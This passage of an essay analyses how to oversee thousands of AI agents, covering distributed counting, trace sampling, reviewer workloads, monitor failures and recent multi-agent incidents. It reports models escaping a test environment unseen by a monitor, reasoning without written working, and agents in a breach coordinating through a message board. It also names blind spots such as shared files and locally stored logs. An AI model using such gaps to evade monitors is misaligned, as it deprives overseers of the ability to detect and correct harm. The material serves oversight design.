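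When one site reaches 100, each of the others may have counted anywhere from 0 to 99. In a simple method from *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012), a coordinator then collects every site's count, subtracts the sum from the limit and divides what is left equally among the sites. This takes few messages if purchases are spread evenly, because one round may use up nearly the whole limit. If they all happen at one site, each round uses up only about 1% of what is left. Getting close to the limit then takes more than 400 rounds of about 300 messages (a request, a reply and a new threshold for each site). The total is over 120,000 messages, compared with 10,000 for reporting every purchase.

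Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi (2008), in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, avoid this problem by having the coordinator wait for many signals before it acts. At first, each site sends a signal after every 50 purchases. Once the coordinator has 100 signals, at least 5,000 purchases have happened. Each site has fewer than 50 unreported ones, so the total is still below 10,000. The coordinator then tells the sites to halve the number of purchases per signal, and the process repeats:

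| Round | Purchases per signal | Purchases reported by the end of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 8,750 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 9,375 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 9,688 |

If the coordinator raises the alarm after the fifth round, the true total is between 9,688 and 10,000. The procedure takes 900 very short messages, wherever the purchases happen. A limit of 10 million with the same relative accuracy would also take 900 messages. In general, the number of messages is proportional to k log(1/ε), where k is the number of sites and ε is the allowed error as a share of the limit.

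When agents send signals at random, the number of messages needed does not depend on the number of agents. Suppose each of 10,000 agents counts its own tool calls, the limit is 100 million calls in total, and the alarm can be up to 10% early. After every four calls, an agent sends a signal with a probability of 1 in 10,000. On average, the coordinator has received 2,250 signals at 90 million calls and 2,500 at the limit, so it raises the alarm at 2,375. The chance that the alarm comes too early or too late is about 1%. The method with rounds avoids this risk but needs 70,000 messages. With a million agents and a limit 100 times as high, the random method would still need 2,375 signals.

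Reducing communication also reduces what the monitor learns about individual agents. If the calls are spread evenly, about four in five agents never send a signal. If some agents are silent because they are broken or dishonest, silence no longer guarantees that the total is below the limit. Pings can reveal the broken agents but not the dishonest ones.

### Tracking a running total

Knowing the total at all times takes more messages than detecting when it passes a single limit. The obvious method is for each site to report whenever its own count has grown by a fraction ε, such as 1%. Huang, Yi and Zhang (2011), in *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks*, compare this with a random method. If N is the final total, the number of messages is proportional to:

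- (k/ε) log N for the obvious method, which is already the best possible without randomness
- (√k/ε) log N for the random method

With 10,000 sites, the random method therefore needs about 100 times fewer messages, leaving aside constant factors.

Randomness helps because independent errors mostly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 sites have counted 100 million events in total, and the coordinator may be wrong by 1%, or 1 million. Without randomness, it has to allow for every site's error pointing in the same direction, so each site can be off by only 100. With independent random errors, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of sites, so each site can be off by about 10,000.

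Each time a site records an event, it sends its current count to the coordinator with probability p, here 1 in 10,000. The coordinator takes the last count it received from the site and adds 1/p − 1, or 9,999, for the events that have probably happened since. If a site has never reported, the coordinator uses zero. These estimates are right on average, and at any given moment the estimated total has at least a 75% chance of being within 2% of the true total. Running several copies of the method and taking the median of their estimates makes the answer reliable at all times.

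As the total grows, p has to shrink, and the coordinator has to send the new value to the sites. Huang and colleagues prove that this two-way communication is essential, since random methods in which only the sites send messages need as much communication as the obvious method. The full gain also requires k to be at most 1/ε², or 10,000 sites for an error of 1%.

The sum of squares shows whether many agents are aiming at the same target, which a total doesn't. If 100 agents each contact a different address, the sum is 100 × 1² = 100, and if they all contact the same one, it is 100² = 10,000. Monitoring the sum of squares takes far more communication than monitoring a total. For k sites and an error of ε, Cormode and colleagues' method takes roughly k²/ε + (√k/ε)³ bits before logarithmic factors, or about 2 billion for 10,000 sites and an error of 10%. They proved only that the number of bits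 must be at least proportional to k, which left open the possibility of methods that need far fewer.

### Layers of monitors

An aggregation tree spreads the work of collecting reports across layers of monitors. Each monitor combines the reports it receives into one and passes that to the layer above. If each monitor can handle ten reports, 10,000 agents need 1,111 monitors in four layers, with 1,000 in the lowest layer, then 100, then 10, then one at the top. If each combined report is as long as one agent's report, the top monitor receives 20 kilobytes a second instead of 20 megabytes.

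Alarms can get lost on the way up. If each layer passes on a true alarm 90% of the time, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, reach the top. To get 95% of them there, each layer would have to pass on 98.7%. Using fewer layers also helps, if monitors with more to read remain as reliable:

| Reports per monitor | Monitors | Layers | True alarms that reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,111 | 4 | 66% |
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 81% |
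| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that each layer loses alarms independently. If all the monitors run the same model and overlook the same alarms, the upper layers lose no further alarms and 90% reach the top. But the missing 10% are then always of the same kind, and an attacker who learns which kind can stay hidden. Urgent alarms could also skip the middle layers and go straight to the top, but the top monitor would then get more false alarms, which the middle layers would have filtered out.

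The choice of summary determines what the top monitor can notice. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents normally makes ten calls an hour to outside systems:

| What happens | Average | Maximum | Agents above 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent behaves normally | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One agent makes 1,000 calls | 10.1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 700 agents make 12 calls each | 10.14 | 12 | 0 |
| Half the agents make 20 calls and half make none | 10 | 20 | 0 |

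The average barely changes when one agent makes 100 times as many calls as usual, and doesn't change at all when half the agents stop working and the others double their calls. The maximum reveals the single agent but not how many others are behaving unusually. A table of how many agents fall into each range of calls would reveal all three changes. These tables are also easy to combine, because each monitor only has to add up the ones it receives from below. But they wouldn't show whether the 700 agents were all calling the same system, so the monitors would need to choose a separate summary for that in advance.

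### Why no monitor sees a single instant

Reports take different amounts of time to arrive, and the clocks on different machines disagree, so the latest reports from 10,000 agents describe slightly different moments. Suppose agent A has a budget of $100 and transfers $50 to agent B, which has nothing. A monitor that reads A's balance before the transfer and B's after it counts a total of $150. One that reads A's balance after the transfer but B's before the money arrives counts only $50. An overseer could mistake the first total for fraud and the second for theft.

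According to the CSE138 notes *Snapshots of Distributed Systems*, a consistent snapshot that includes an event must also include every event that led to it. A snapshot that includes B's receipt of the money must therefore include A's payment, which avoids the false $150. To avoid the false $50, the snapshot must also include messages still in transit.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport) showed how to take such a snapshot without stopping the system. *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (Kshemkalyani and Singhal, 2008) set out the rules. A channel here carries messages in one direction, in the order they were sent.

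1. Any agent can start. It records its own state and sends a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. When an agent receives its first marker, it records its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends markers on all its outgoing channels.
3. When a marker arrives on any other channel, the agent records the messages that came through that channel after it recorded its own state. These were in transit.
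4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming channel.

Suppose B starts a snapshot while A's $50 is on its way. B records a budget of zero and sends a marker to A. When the marker arrives, A records $50 and sends a marker back. The money reaches B before A's marker does, so B records $50 in transit, and the snapshot adds up to $100.

If 10,000 agents have an average of six links each and messages travel both ways, there are 60,000 channels, and one snapshot takes 60,000 markers. The recorded states still have to reach the overseer, and by then they are out of date. Chandy and Lamport therefore recommend snapshots for stable properties, which remain true once they become true. One example is a deadlock, in which agents wait for one another forever. Snapshots are much less useful for catching two agents that exchange a password and then delete it, because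 the exchange and the deletion could both happen between one snapshot and the next.

The method also requires a complete list of communication channels. It would miss the empty file that misled agents in the AI Village, because agents read and write files without sending each other messages. An overseer can fix this by treating shared storage as another agent that records its own contents.

The order of messages also limits where information could have gone. If D talks to E at noon and to C at one o'clock, D could have passed information from E to C but not from C to E, because D had already finished talking to E. An ordinary interaction graph shows the links D–E and D–C but not their order.

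Bakiri, Dubut and Mover (2026), in *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, built a program that checks for such chains. It checks whether every agent can get a message to a chosen agent within a given time and number of links, and returns yes, no or, if the records don't yet cover enough time, undetermined. In June 2026, they tested it on simulations of mobile agents that divided up places to visit. Checking chains towards one agent took an average of 17 milliseconds per time step with 30 agents and 142 milliseconds with 50. Checking chains towards all 50 would take about 50 times as long, or 7 seconds per step, which they consider impractical.

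The time per step increased eightfold while the number of agents rose by two-thirds. If it kept growing at that rate, 1,000 agents would take about ten hours per step. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two measurements, and because the agents shared an area of fixed size, so those in larger groups had more neighbours. The program also works on complete recordings in one place. Bakiri and colleagues plan a live version and suggest that each agent could check the chains that lead to itself, using only the communication it receives.

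### When monitors share only some of their readings

Kalman's test assumes that all readings reach one place. Sometimes the monitors could work out every agent's state together, but no single monitor can do so alone. Sending every reading to every monitor would solve this but would take many messages. Alexandru, Pequito and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Observability with Limited Communication Between Sensors*, looked for a way that takes fewer.

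In their design, each monitor stores one number. In every period, it replaces that number with a weighted sum of the old number, its own reading and the numbers from the monitors that send to it. No monitor ever transmits its estimate of the whole system. For every monitor to be able to recover the full state from what it receives, two conditions must hold:

- A path leads to it from every agent and every other monitor.
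- The numbers reach it through enough separate routes to keep different agents' effects apart.

The paper states the second condition in terms of matching, the method used earlier for dilations. A monitor that receives only the sum of two constant readings can't recover either one, as with two agents that feed one queue. A direct link from one of the monitors that took the readings would let it recover both. When both conditions hold and the monitors' combined readings are enough, almost any choice of weights works.

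Finding the fewest links to add is NP-hard, but Alexandru and colleagues give a fast method that they expect to come close to the minimum in practice. They tested it on a simplified model of a brain with 34 regions and five monitors. One monitor exchanged numbers with each of the other four, which had no links among themselves. Adding a single one-way link between two of those four let every monitor recover the activity of all 34 regions. Each monitor still sends one number per period, whereas sharing full estimates would take 34.

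This design depends on a known, linear model, and the analysis leaves out noise. It could suit monitors of queues or payment flows, but a single number per period is unlikely to carry enough information about language-model agents.

### Which traces to keep

Storing every trace can be expensive, so operators often keep only a sample. A trace consists of spans, each recording one step, such as a model call, with its start and end times. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical agent run has tens to a few hundred spans, and gives an example with 64. If the 10,000 agents each produce one 2-kilobyte span a second and a run has 64 spans, they complete about 13.5 million runs a day.

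With head sampling, a system decides at the start of a run whether to record it. Google's tracing system Dapper, described in 2010, at first recorded about one request in 1,024. Recording every request slowed web search by about 16%, but when Dapper recorded one in 16, the slowdown was within the measurement error. Google's engineers reasoned that any notable pattern in a busy service would occur thousands of times, so a small sample would still include it.

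This reasoning works for a slow database but not for a single breach. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jaeger, a widely used tracing tool, records 0.1% of requests by default. At that rate, the operator of the 10,000 agents would keep about 13,500 of the 13.5 million runs each day. If ten of those 13.5 million runs were harmful, the chance of keeping at least one would be 1%. The chance of keeping both of two related runs would be one in a million, because the system decides on each run separately.

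Tail sampling records every run and decides at the end which ones to keep. It can pick out runs with error codes, long delays or unusual steps. But the collector has to receive everything first, so it needs 100 times the capacity needed for a 1% head sample. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, tail sampling with OpenTelemetry halved the number of requests that a system could handle. They also found that commercial products set low limits on incoming data. Beyond those limits, the products switch to head sampling or drop individual spans.

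Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise called retroactive sampling. Each machine records everything in its own memory and sends nothing until a trigger, such as an error, occurs somewhere. Each request leaves a trail of the machines it has visited, which the system can follow back to collect the whole trace. Uncollected records are lost when the memory fills up, perhaps after tens of seconds.

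| Method | Rare events it catches | Rare events it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 0.1% | One in 1,000, whether or not anything looks wrong | Nearly every one-off event |
| Tail sampling | Runs whose own records show a symptom | Harm recorded as a success, and patterns visible only across several runs |
| Retroactive sampling | Runs with a symptom, and related runs, if a trigger goes off quickly | Harm without a trigger, and harm that comes to light after the memory is overwritten |

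Misconduct by agents often causes no errors or delays. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger, for example, may finish on time with no error code. Filters that look for errors and delays would usually discard its trace, while head sampling, which selects runs at random when they start, would give it the same small chance of being kept as any other run. An operator that keeps every flagged run plus a random sample of the rest can therefore find known symptoms and estimate how common unknown ones are. However, tail samplers typically wait only about ten seconds for a trace to be complete, so they may evaluate a long agent run before it finishes.

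Researchers disagree about whether to keep parts of traces. Zhang and colleagues consider a partial trace of limited value because it no longer shows the whole path of a request. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) instead selects individual spans, so that part of a run can be kept without the rest. Separately, *Gleaner* (2026) criticizes existing tail samplers for relying almost entirely on coarse information about each span.

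The case for sampling is also weaker for language-model agents than it was for web search. A model call takes seconds, so recording it hardly slows the agent down. At 1.7 terabytes a day, 30 days of full traces for the 10,000 agents would take up about 52 terabytes. A company could afford to store that much, though reading the traces would be harder than storing them.

Some companies may leave these choices to an agent. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes one that responds to alerts about high cloud costs. It weighs the savings against the loss of detail, recommends a sampling policy to the user and then deletes traces under that policy. Such an agent determines what investigators can find later, so it shouldn't control the traces of its own actions.

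### What a trace needs to record

A trace is of little use if it leaves out what an investigator needs. Traces of ordinary software mostly contain calls in a fixed format between known services. *Agent System Operations* points out that agents generate their inputs and outputs as they go, so the trace has to contain these at every step. *When Agentic Executions Fail* adds to this list the identity of each agent, the decisions of any safety filters, and the timing and status of every message between agents.

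Several recent tools build on OpenTelemetry, the instrumentation toolkit described earlier, and add fields for agents. *AgentTrace* (2026) can convert each event in an agent's log into an OpenTelemetry span. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) uses separate span types for model calls, messages sent and messages received. A model call's span can include a preview of the prompt and a hash, a short code computed from the prompt. Readers of the log can use the hash to confirm that a prompt found elsewhere is the same one, but they can't reconstruct a lost prompt from it.

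The monitoring system also has to link spans from different machines. *Traccia* (2026), a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry, does this with the W3C Trace Context web standard. Each message between services carries a header that identifies the trace and the step that sent it, so the receiver can attach its own spans in the right place. If an agent passes information through a shared file, or through a channel that the designers didn't know about, no header goes with it, and the overseer gets two traces that look unrelated.

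*AgentTrace* never lets a recording failure interrupt the agent. If it can't send its spans, it writes them to a file on the agent's own machine. This keeps a business running through an outage, but an agent that can block the connection can also keep working while the only record is in a file it may be able to edit. For agents with access to payments or passwords, an overseer may prefer to make the agent stop when its records stop arriving.

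## How the work of oversight grows with the number of agents

A system with ten times as many agents produces about ten times as many traces, but the work of judging them can grow much faster, depending on whether the overseer has to examine single agents, pairs of agents or whole groups.

### Agents, pairs and groups

A system of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more:

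| Agents | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10^301 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 10^3010 |

Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 multiplies the pairs by 100. Groups grow faster still, because each new agent roughly doubles their number.

The overseer's work depends on how many agents' traces are needed to reveal a failure. If an agent deletes a customer database, its own trace shows the deletion, so one check per agent is enough. Other failures become visible only when someone compares the traces of two agents. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that has permission for some action and carries it out for another agent that doesn't. The request can look routine in one trace while the action looks authorised in the other. Some harm appears only in the combined traces of three or more agents. An overseer of 10,000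 agents who didn't know which ones to compare would have about 167 billion groups of three to check.

Most pairs never interact, however. If the 10,000 agents have six links each on average, there are 30,000 links, or 0.06% of all pairs. Shared files add indirect links. A document that 500 agents can edit connects 124,750 pairs, but treating the document as its own node reduces this to 500 links, one for each agent.

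Sparse links also leave most small groups unconnected. If each of 10,000 agents has exactly six links, at most 150,000 groups of three are connected. For larger groups, the arrangement of the links matters more than their number. In a ring of 10,000 agents, the connected groups are runs of neighboring agents, and there are about 100 million of them. A star of the same size has one link fewer, but its hub forms a connected group with any selection of the outer agents, which makes 2^9,999 groups.

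### How many reviewers 10,000 agents need

Even when one check per action is enough, people may struggle to keep up. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 200 actions a day and 0.01% of the actions are harmful. That makes 2 million actions, 200 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 1% then produces:

- 198 flags on harmful actions
- 19,998 flags on harmless ones

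About 99% of the 20,196 flags are false, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. At two minutes per flag, reviewing all the flags takes 673 hours, or about 84 reviewers working eight-hour days. At ten minutes per flag, the figure used for the retailer, it would take about 420 reviewers.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last two harmful actions:

| Arrangement | Flags a day | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed | Reviewers |
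|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of 1% | 20,196 | 1% | 2 | 84 |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 2,198 | 9% | 2 | 9 |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 398 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Rate of 1%, then a second check that passes on 95% of real flags and 5% of false ones | 1,188 | 16% | 12 | 5 |
| The same, but the second check passes on half of the false flags | 10,187 | 2% | 12 | 42 |

The lower false alarm rates assume that the monitor still catches 99% of harmful actions, but a stricter threshold usually makes it miss more of them. The last row shows the result when the second check repeats many of the first one's mistakes, as AI monitors often repeat each other's.

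Commercial products already use second checks. Inc. Russia describes Watcher, a tool from the research company Apollo Research that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A fast general filter passes suspicious activity to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person to confirm it.

If error rates stayed the same, 100,000 agents would need about 840 reviewers. The operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% to manage with 84. Even a monitor with no false alarms would produce 1,980 real flags a day, enough work for eight reviewers.

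These figures assume that reviewers judge every flag correctly, which may be hard when each reviewer gets 240 flags a day and only two or three are real. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It also argues that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight needs. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can become overloaded in this way long before any failure reveals it.

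They suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. An operator can measure what reviewers miss by planting known harmful actions in the queue and comparing how many they recognise under normal load and with plenty of time. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the planted actions with enough time but only 60% at 240 flags a day. At that load, they would recognise 119 of the 198 harmful actions that the monitor flagged and miss 79. The monitor missed another two, so 81 of the day's 200 harmful actions would get through.

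AI developers already leave most of this judging to machines. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI. An AI monitor at OpenAI covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Anthropic uses several automated layers before human review, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. At that pace, they would need almost 13 years to read one summary for each of a single day's 20,196 flags, though a summary can cover many actions.

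The same analysis found that a warning can arrive after the company has accepted the code. When people review an agent's work, they also receive the agent's explanation of it, which makes their judgment less independent. Adding reviewers would not solve that problem, but giving them the code before the explanation might help.

### Must oversight fall behind?

The review load suggests a general argument that oversight must fall behind as systems grow:

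1. Agents can multiply faster than reviewers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software agents are easy to copy and that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Each new reviewer has to learn the job separately.
2. The work of checking grows at least as fast as the number of agents, and faster if the evidence lies in pairs or groups.
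3. People have to make the final judgments.
4. Activity that nobody has judged can do serious harm.

If all four premises hold, people will judge a shrinking share of what agents do, and the amount of potentially harmful activity that nobody has judged will keep growing. Suppose the number of agents doubles every year while the number of reviewers rises by 10%. After five years there are 32 times as many agents and about 1.6 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer is responsible for about 20 times as many agents and over 600 times as many pairs of agents.

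The first premise describes something operators can do but don't have to. A company could wait to add agents until it has enough reviewers, although it would lose much of the speed and savings that make agents attractive. The last premise is also too broad. Automated rules can handle low-stakes, reversible actions, and random audits can estimate how common misconduct is without needing a larger sample as the system grows. But neither is enough if one missed action could be catastrophic.

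#### Automated monitors

An operator can add an automated monitor for every new agent, so human judgment need not limit how much gets checked. The cost of checking then grows in proportion to the number of agents. But the human workload stays constant only if the number of flags that reach people doesn't grow, so either the filters must keep improving or automated systems must make more of the final decisions.

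The monitored agents also have to remain monitorable. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common approach in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

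The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says, citing the institute's figures, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning therefore has less to read. OpenAI's own documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

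The institute also tested whether models could leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so these successes made up about 16% of all its runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

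An overseer might not notice such a decline from the number of flags. If the monitor of 10,000 agents caught only 55% of harmful actions instead of 99%, it would miss 90 a day instead of two. The flags would fall only from 20,196 to 20,108, so the same 84 reviewers would be just as busy. Regular tests with planted harmful actions would reveal the decline if the planted actions resemble the ones the monitor has started to miss.

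#### Sparse interaction and limits on contact

Checking pairs of agents can remain manageable if each agent interacts with only a few others. With six links per agent, growing from 10,000 to 100,000 agents raises the number of links from 30,000 to 300,000. But if each agent contacts 1% of the others, the number rises from about 500,000 to 50 million. Sparse interaction therefore helps as the system grows only if the number of contacts per agent stays roughly constant.

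An operator can enforce this by limiting who may contact whom. If it divides the 10,000 agents into 1,000 closed teams of ten, the teams contain 45,000 pairs and about a million groups of two or more, few enough for a program to check all of them.

The limits have to cover shared files as well as messages, and something outside the agents has to enforce them. Reid and colleagues recommend a list of approved tools and services for each agent. They also say an agent should treat a web address from an outsider as information, not as an instruction to connect. The drawback of closed teams is that agents in different teams can't help each other. Many companies already accept a similar drawback with their customer-facing agents, which get narrow tasks and often work one at a time.

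Teams with no direct contact can still affect one another through a shared market or shared customers. Limits on contact reduce the work of checking messages, but they don't remove the need to watch the teams' combined effects.

### Supervisors for identical agents

If many agents are copies of one another, the overseer may be able to treat them as interchangeable. *Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems with Partial Observation* (Liu, Komenda and Li, 2021) presents a design for a supervisor, a program that monitors events and determines which actions to allow next. The supervisor's size does not depend on the number of agents. The design is meant for systems such as factories, which have a few types of machine but where the number of each type can change.

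Suppose at most two of the 10,000 agents may write to a ledger at once. A supervisor that tracks every agent by name needs 50,005,001 states, one for each possible set of writers: 1 with no writers, 10,000 with one writer and 49,995,000 with two. A supervisor that ignores names needs only three states, for zero, one and two writers. An extra agent adds 10,001 states to the first supervisor and none to the second.

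The general method has five steps:

1. For each type of agent, choose how many may work at the same time, and build a model of that many copies working together.
2. Remove the names from the events, so that "agent 17 starts writing" becomes "an agent starts writing". Combine the resulting templates for the different types.
3. Remove the names from the rules too.
4. Find the supervisor that allows as much as possible under these rules, using only the events it can see.
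5. Put the names back, so that permission for "an agent" applies to every agent of that type.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this supervisor never allows anything that a supervisor built for the whole system would forbid. It may be stricter, because it limits how many agents work in parallel. Raising that limit makes the supervisor less strict but harder to compute.

All agents of a type must have the same possible states and actions, and they must not take joint actions with one another. The rules can't depend on which agent acts. For example, they can't allow agent 17 to write but forbid agent 402 from writing, because the agents' names are removed. If the rules allow a sequence of actions, they must also allow every beginning of that sequence, so an agent can't break a rule and make up for it later.

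The remaining condition concerns hidden events. Suppose the supervisor can see when agents start writing but not when they stop. After two have started, it can't tell whether there is room for a third. The theorem excludes such cases with a requirement on permitted histories that look the same to the supervisor. If the template allows an action after one of them, it must also allow that action after the other, provided the real system could take it there.

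Copies of a language model only partly meet these conditions. They have the same weights but may behave differently because their instructions, memories and conversations differ. The method suits simple permissions, such as ledger access or payment limits, better than it suits judging an agent's plans. It reduces only the supervisor's size and the work of designing it. The supervisor in the example has three states but still has to process every start and stop from 10,000 agents.

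### Patterns across a population

An overseer who approves each agent separately can still miss what the agents do together. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network, and that groups may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. Small changes in how agents are connected can also dramatically change the group's behaviour. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing models together and running open-ended simulations.

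The work of testing a multi-agent system grows quickly as agents are added. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states of the whole system grows combinatorially with the number of agents. Testers also have to repeat each run, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The agents may also adapt to one another, and the links between them can change after deployment.

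Some population-level patterns are much easier to detect than one would expect from the number of possible groups. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch to the same electricity supplier after a small price cut. The supplier then raises its price, and they all leave. Each agent does what its owner wants, but together they make the market unstable. An overseer can detect this by counting how many agents switch each hour, without comparing any groups. Reid and colleagues propose pausing or slowing trade when such a measure gets too high, and requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the trade so that people have time to react.

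This works because the overseer knows what to count. If a chain of monitors passes up only the number of switches, the overseer won't learn that sellers have settled on high prices. The sellers' agents can reach that result by watching one another's prices, so their messages may contain no evidence of it. The overseer would need data on the prices.

#### What the recent incidents show

In August 2026, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reviewed three major incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Claude agents in an espionage campaign. Anderson writes that Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the harm in tasks spread across several agents. To Anderson's knowledge, all current monitoring protocols examine each agent's record separately.

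If the 10,000 agents work for 500 customers, the overseer could find a case like this by combining the records of each customer's agents and making 500 checks instead of 10^3010. The overseer would need to know whom each agent works for, and it would miss a case spread across several accounts if it couldn't tell that they belonged to the same customer.

The OpenAI breach described earlier is weaker evidence about the limits of monitoring, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for those evaluations. California sued the company in November 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

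The records show that OpenAI cleared a message board the agents had set up, but did not detect what it was at the time. The board later came back. Investigators afterwards found reasoning in which an agent justified continuing the attack because its peers were doing the same. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to stop or report the others. But the agents that found the board were probably misbehaving already, so this is weak evidence of what other agents would have done.

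In the remaining incident, the UK institute found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in different test runs had interacted through public code repositories. An overseer who treated each run as a separate system would have left those links out of the interaction graph.

It is less clear how much agents gain from working together. In the OpenAI breach, some agents used methods that others had shared. But Anthropic found that groups of agents discovered about as many software flaws as separate agents using the same amount of computing. Anderson suspects that coordination matters more in real attacks than in that test.

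Agents that influence one another can also go wrong at the same time, which makes the average review load misleading. Suppose that on one day, 500 of the 10,000 agents start taking only harmful actions. The monitor would produce about 118,000 flags, enough work for roughly 490 reviewers. About 84% of the flags would be correct, so a small sample would show that something was badly wrong. An overseer with the authority to stop the agents could then do so without reading the whole queue. But Help Net Security reports that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found nobody named in AI developers' public documents as having the power to pause or restrict a model.

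Investigating an incident afterwards also takes automated help. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside reviewers of the OpenAI breach, said there was too much data to work through without AI, according to Inc. Russia. The software developer Simon Willison is more sceptical of AI monitors, because a harmful model might try to deceive them. He prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis, and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its networks thoroughly enough. The two views are compatible, since conventional tools can preserve records that people later search with AI.

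### Access across organisations

An overseer can combine records only if it can get them. Suppose ten companies own 1,000 agents each. Each company can examine the 499,500 pairs among its own agents, which are about 1% of the 49,995,000 pairs in the system. Even if all ten check their own agents perfectly, that leaves 45 million pairs that cross company boundaries, and no single company has complete records for those. Perhaps few of these pairs ever interact, but it can be hard to find out which ones do.

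Under the EU's AI Act, the company that trains a model, the one that builds an agent with it and the one that uses the agent can have different duties. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this division fragments responsibility, and that the Act's intermittent monitoring does not give regulators suitable tools to oversee agents or intervene in their actions.

Agent identifiers and activity logs are one way to improve access. An identifier is a lasting label for one agent, and an activity log records what that agent did. Reid and colleagues say that identifiers should distinguish between copies of the same agent and link each copy to an accountable owner.

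Suppose company P's purchasing agent has a limit of 100 servers but orders 1,000 from company Q's sales agent. P's log shows what its agent was allowed to order, and Q's log shows the order it received. If the records share identifiers, an investigator can match them and find out whether the number was already wrong when the order left P. Each company can also sign its entries and put them in a shared log that nobody can change unnoticed. A signature makes a company answerable for an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true.

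According to Blycha and colleagues, current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to at least one legally identifiable person or organisation. Agents outside the register would remain a problem unless companies refused to deal with them.

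Monitoring reduces privacy. If a person's assistant uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a job website, anyone who can combine the three logs may learn about the person's health, debts and plans to change jobs. Full logs of messages can reveal even more, including information about people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

Companies can reduce the risk by replacing names and account numbers with placeholders before they share a log. An assistant could also use a different identifier at each company, with a registry that links the identifiers only during an investigation. The registry would itself hold sensitive information and need protection from outsiders and its own staff.

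Companies can sometimes find a shared problem without exchanging personal records. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. An overseer could similarly check totals from every company for unusual activity and request identifiable logs only when it finds some. This would protect the privacy of people whose agents do nothing unusual, but it would miss misconduct that leaves the totals unchanged.
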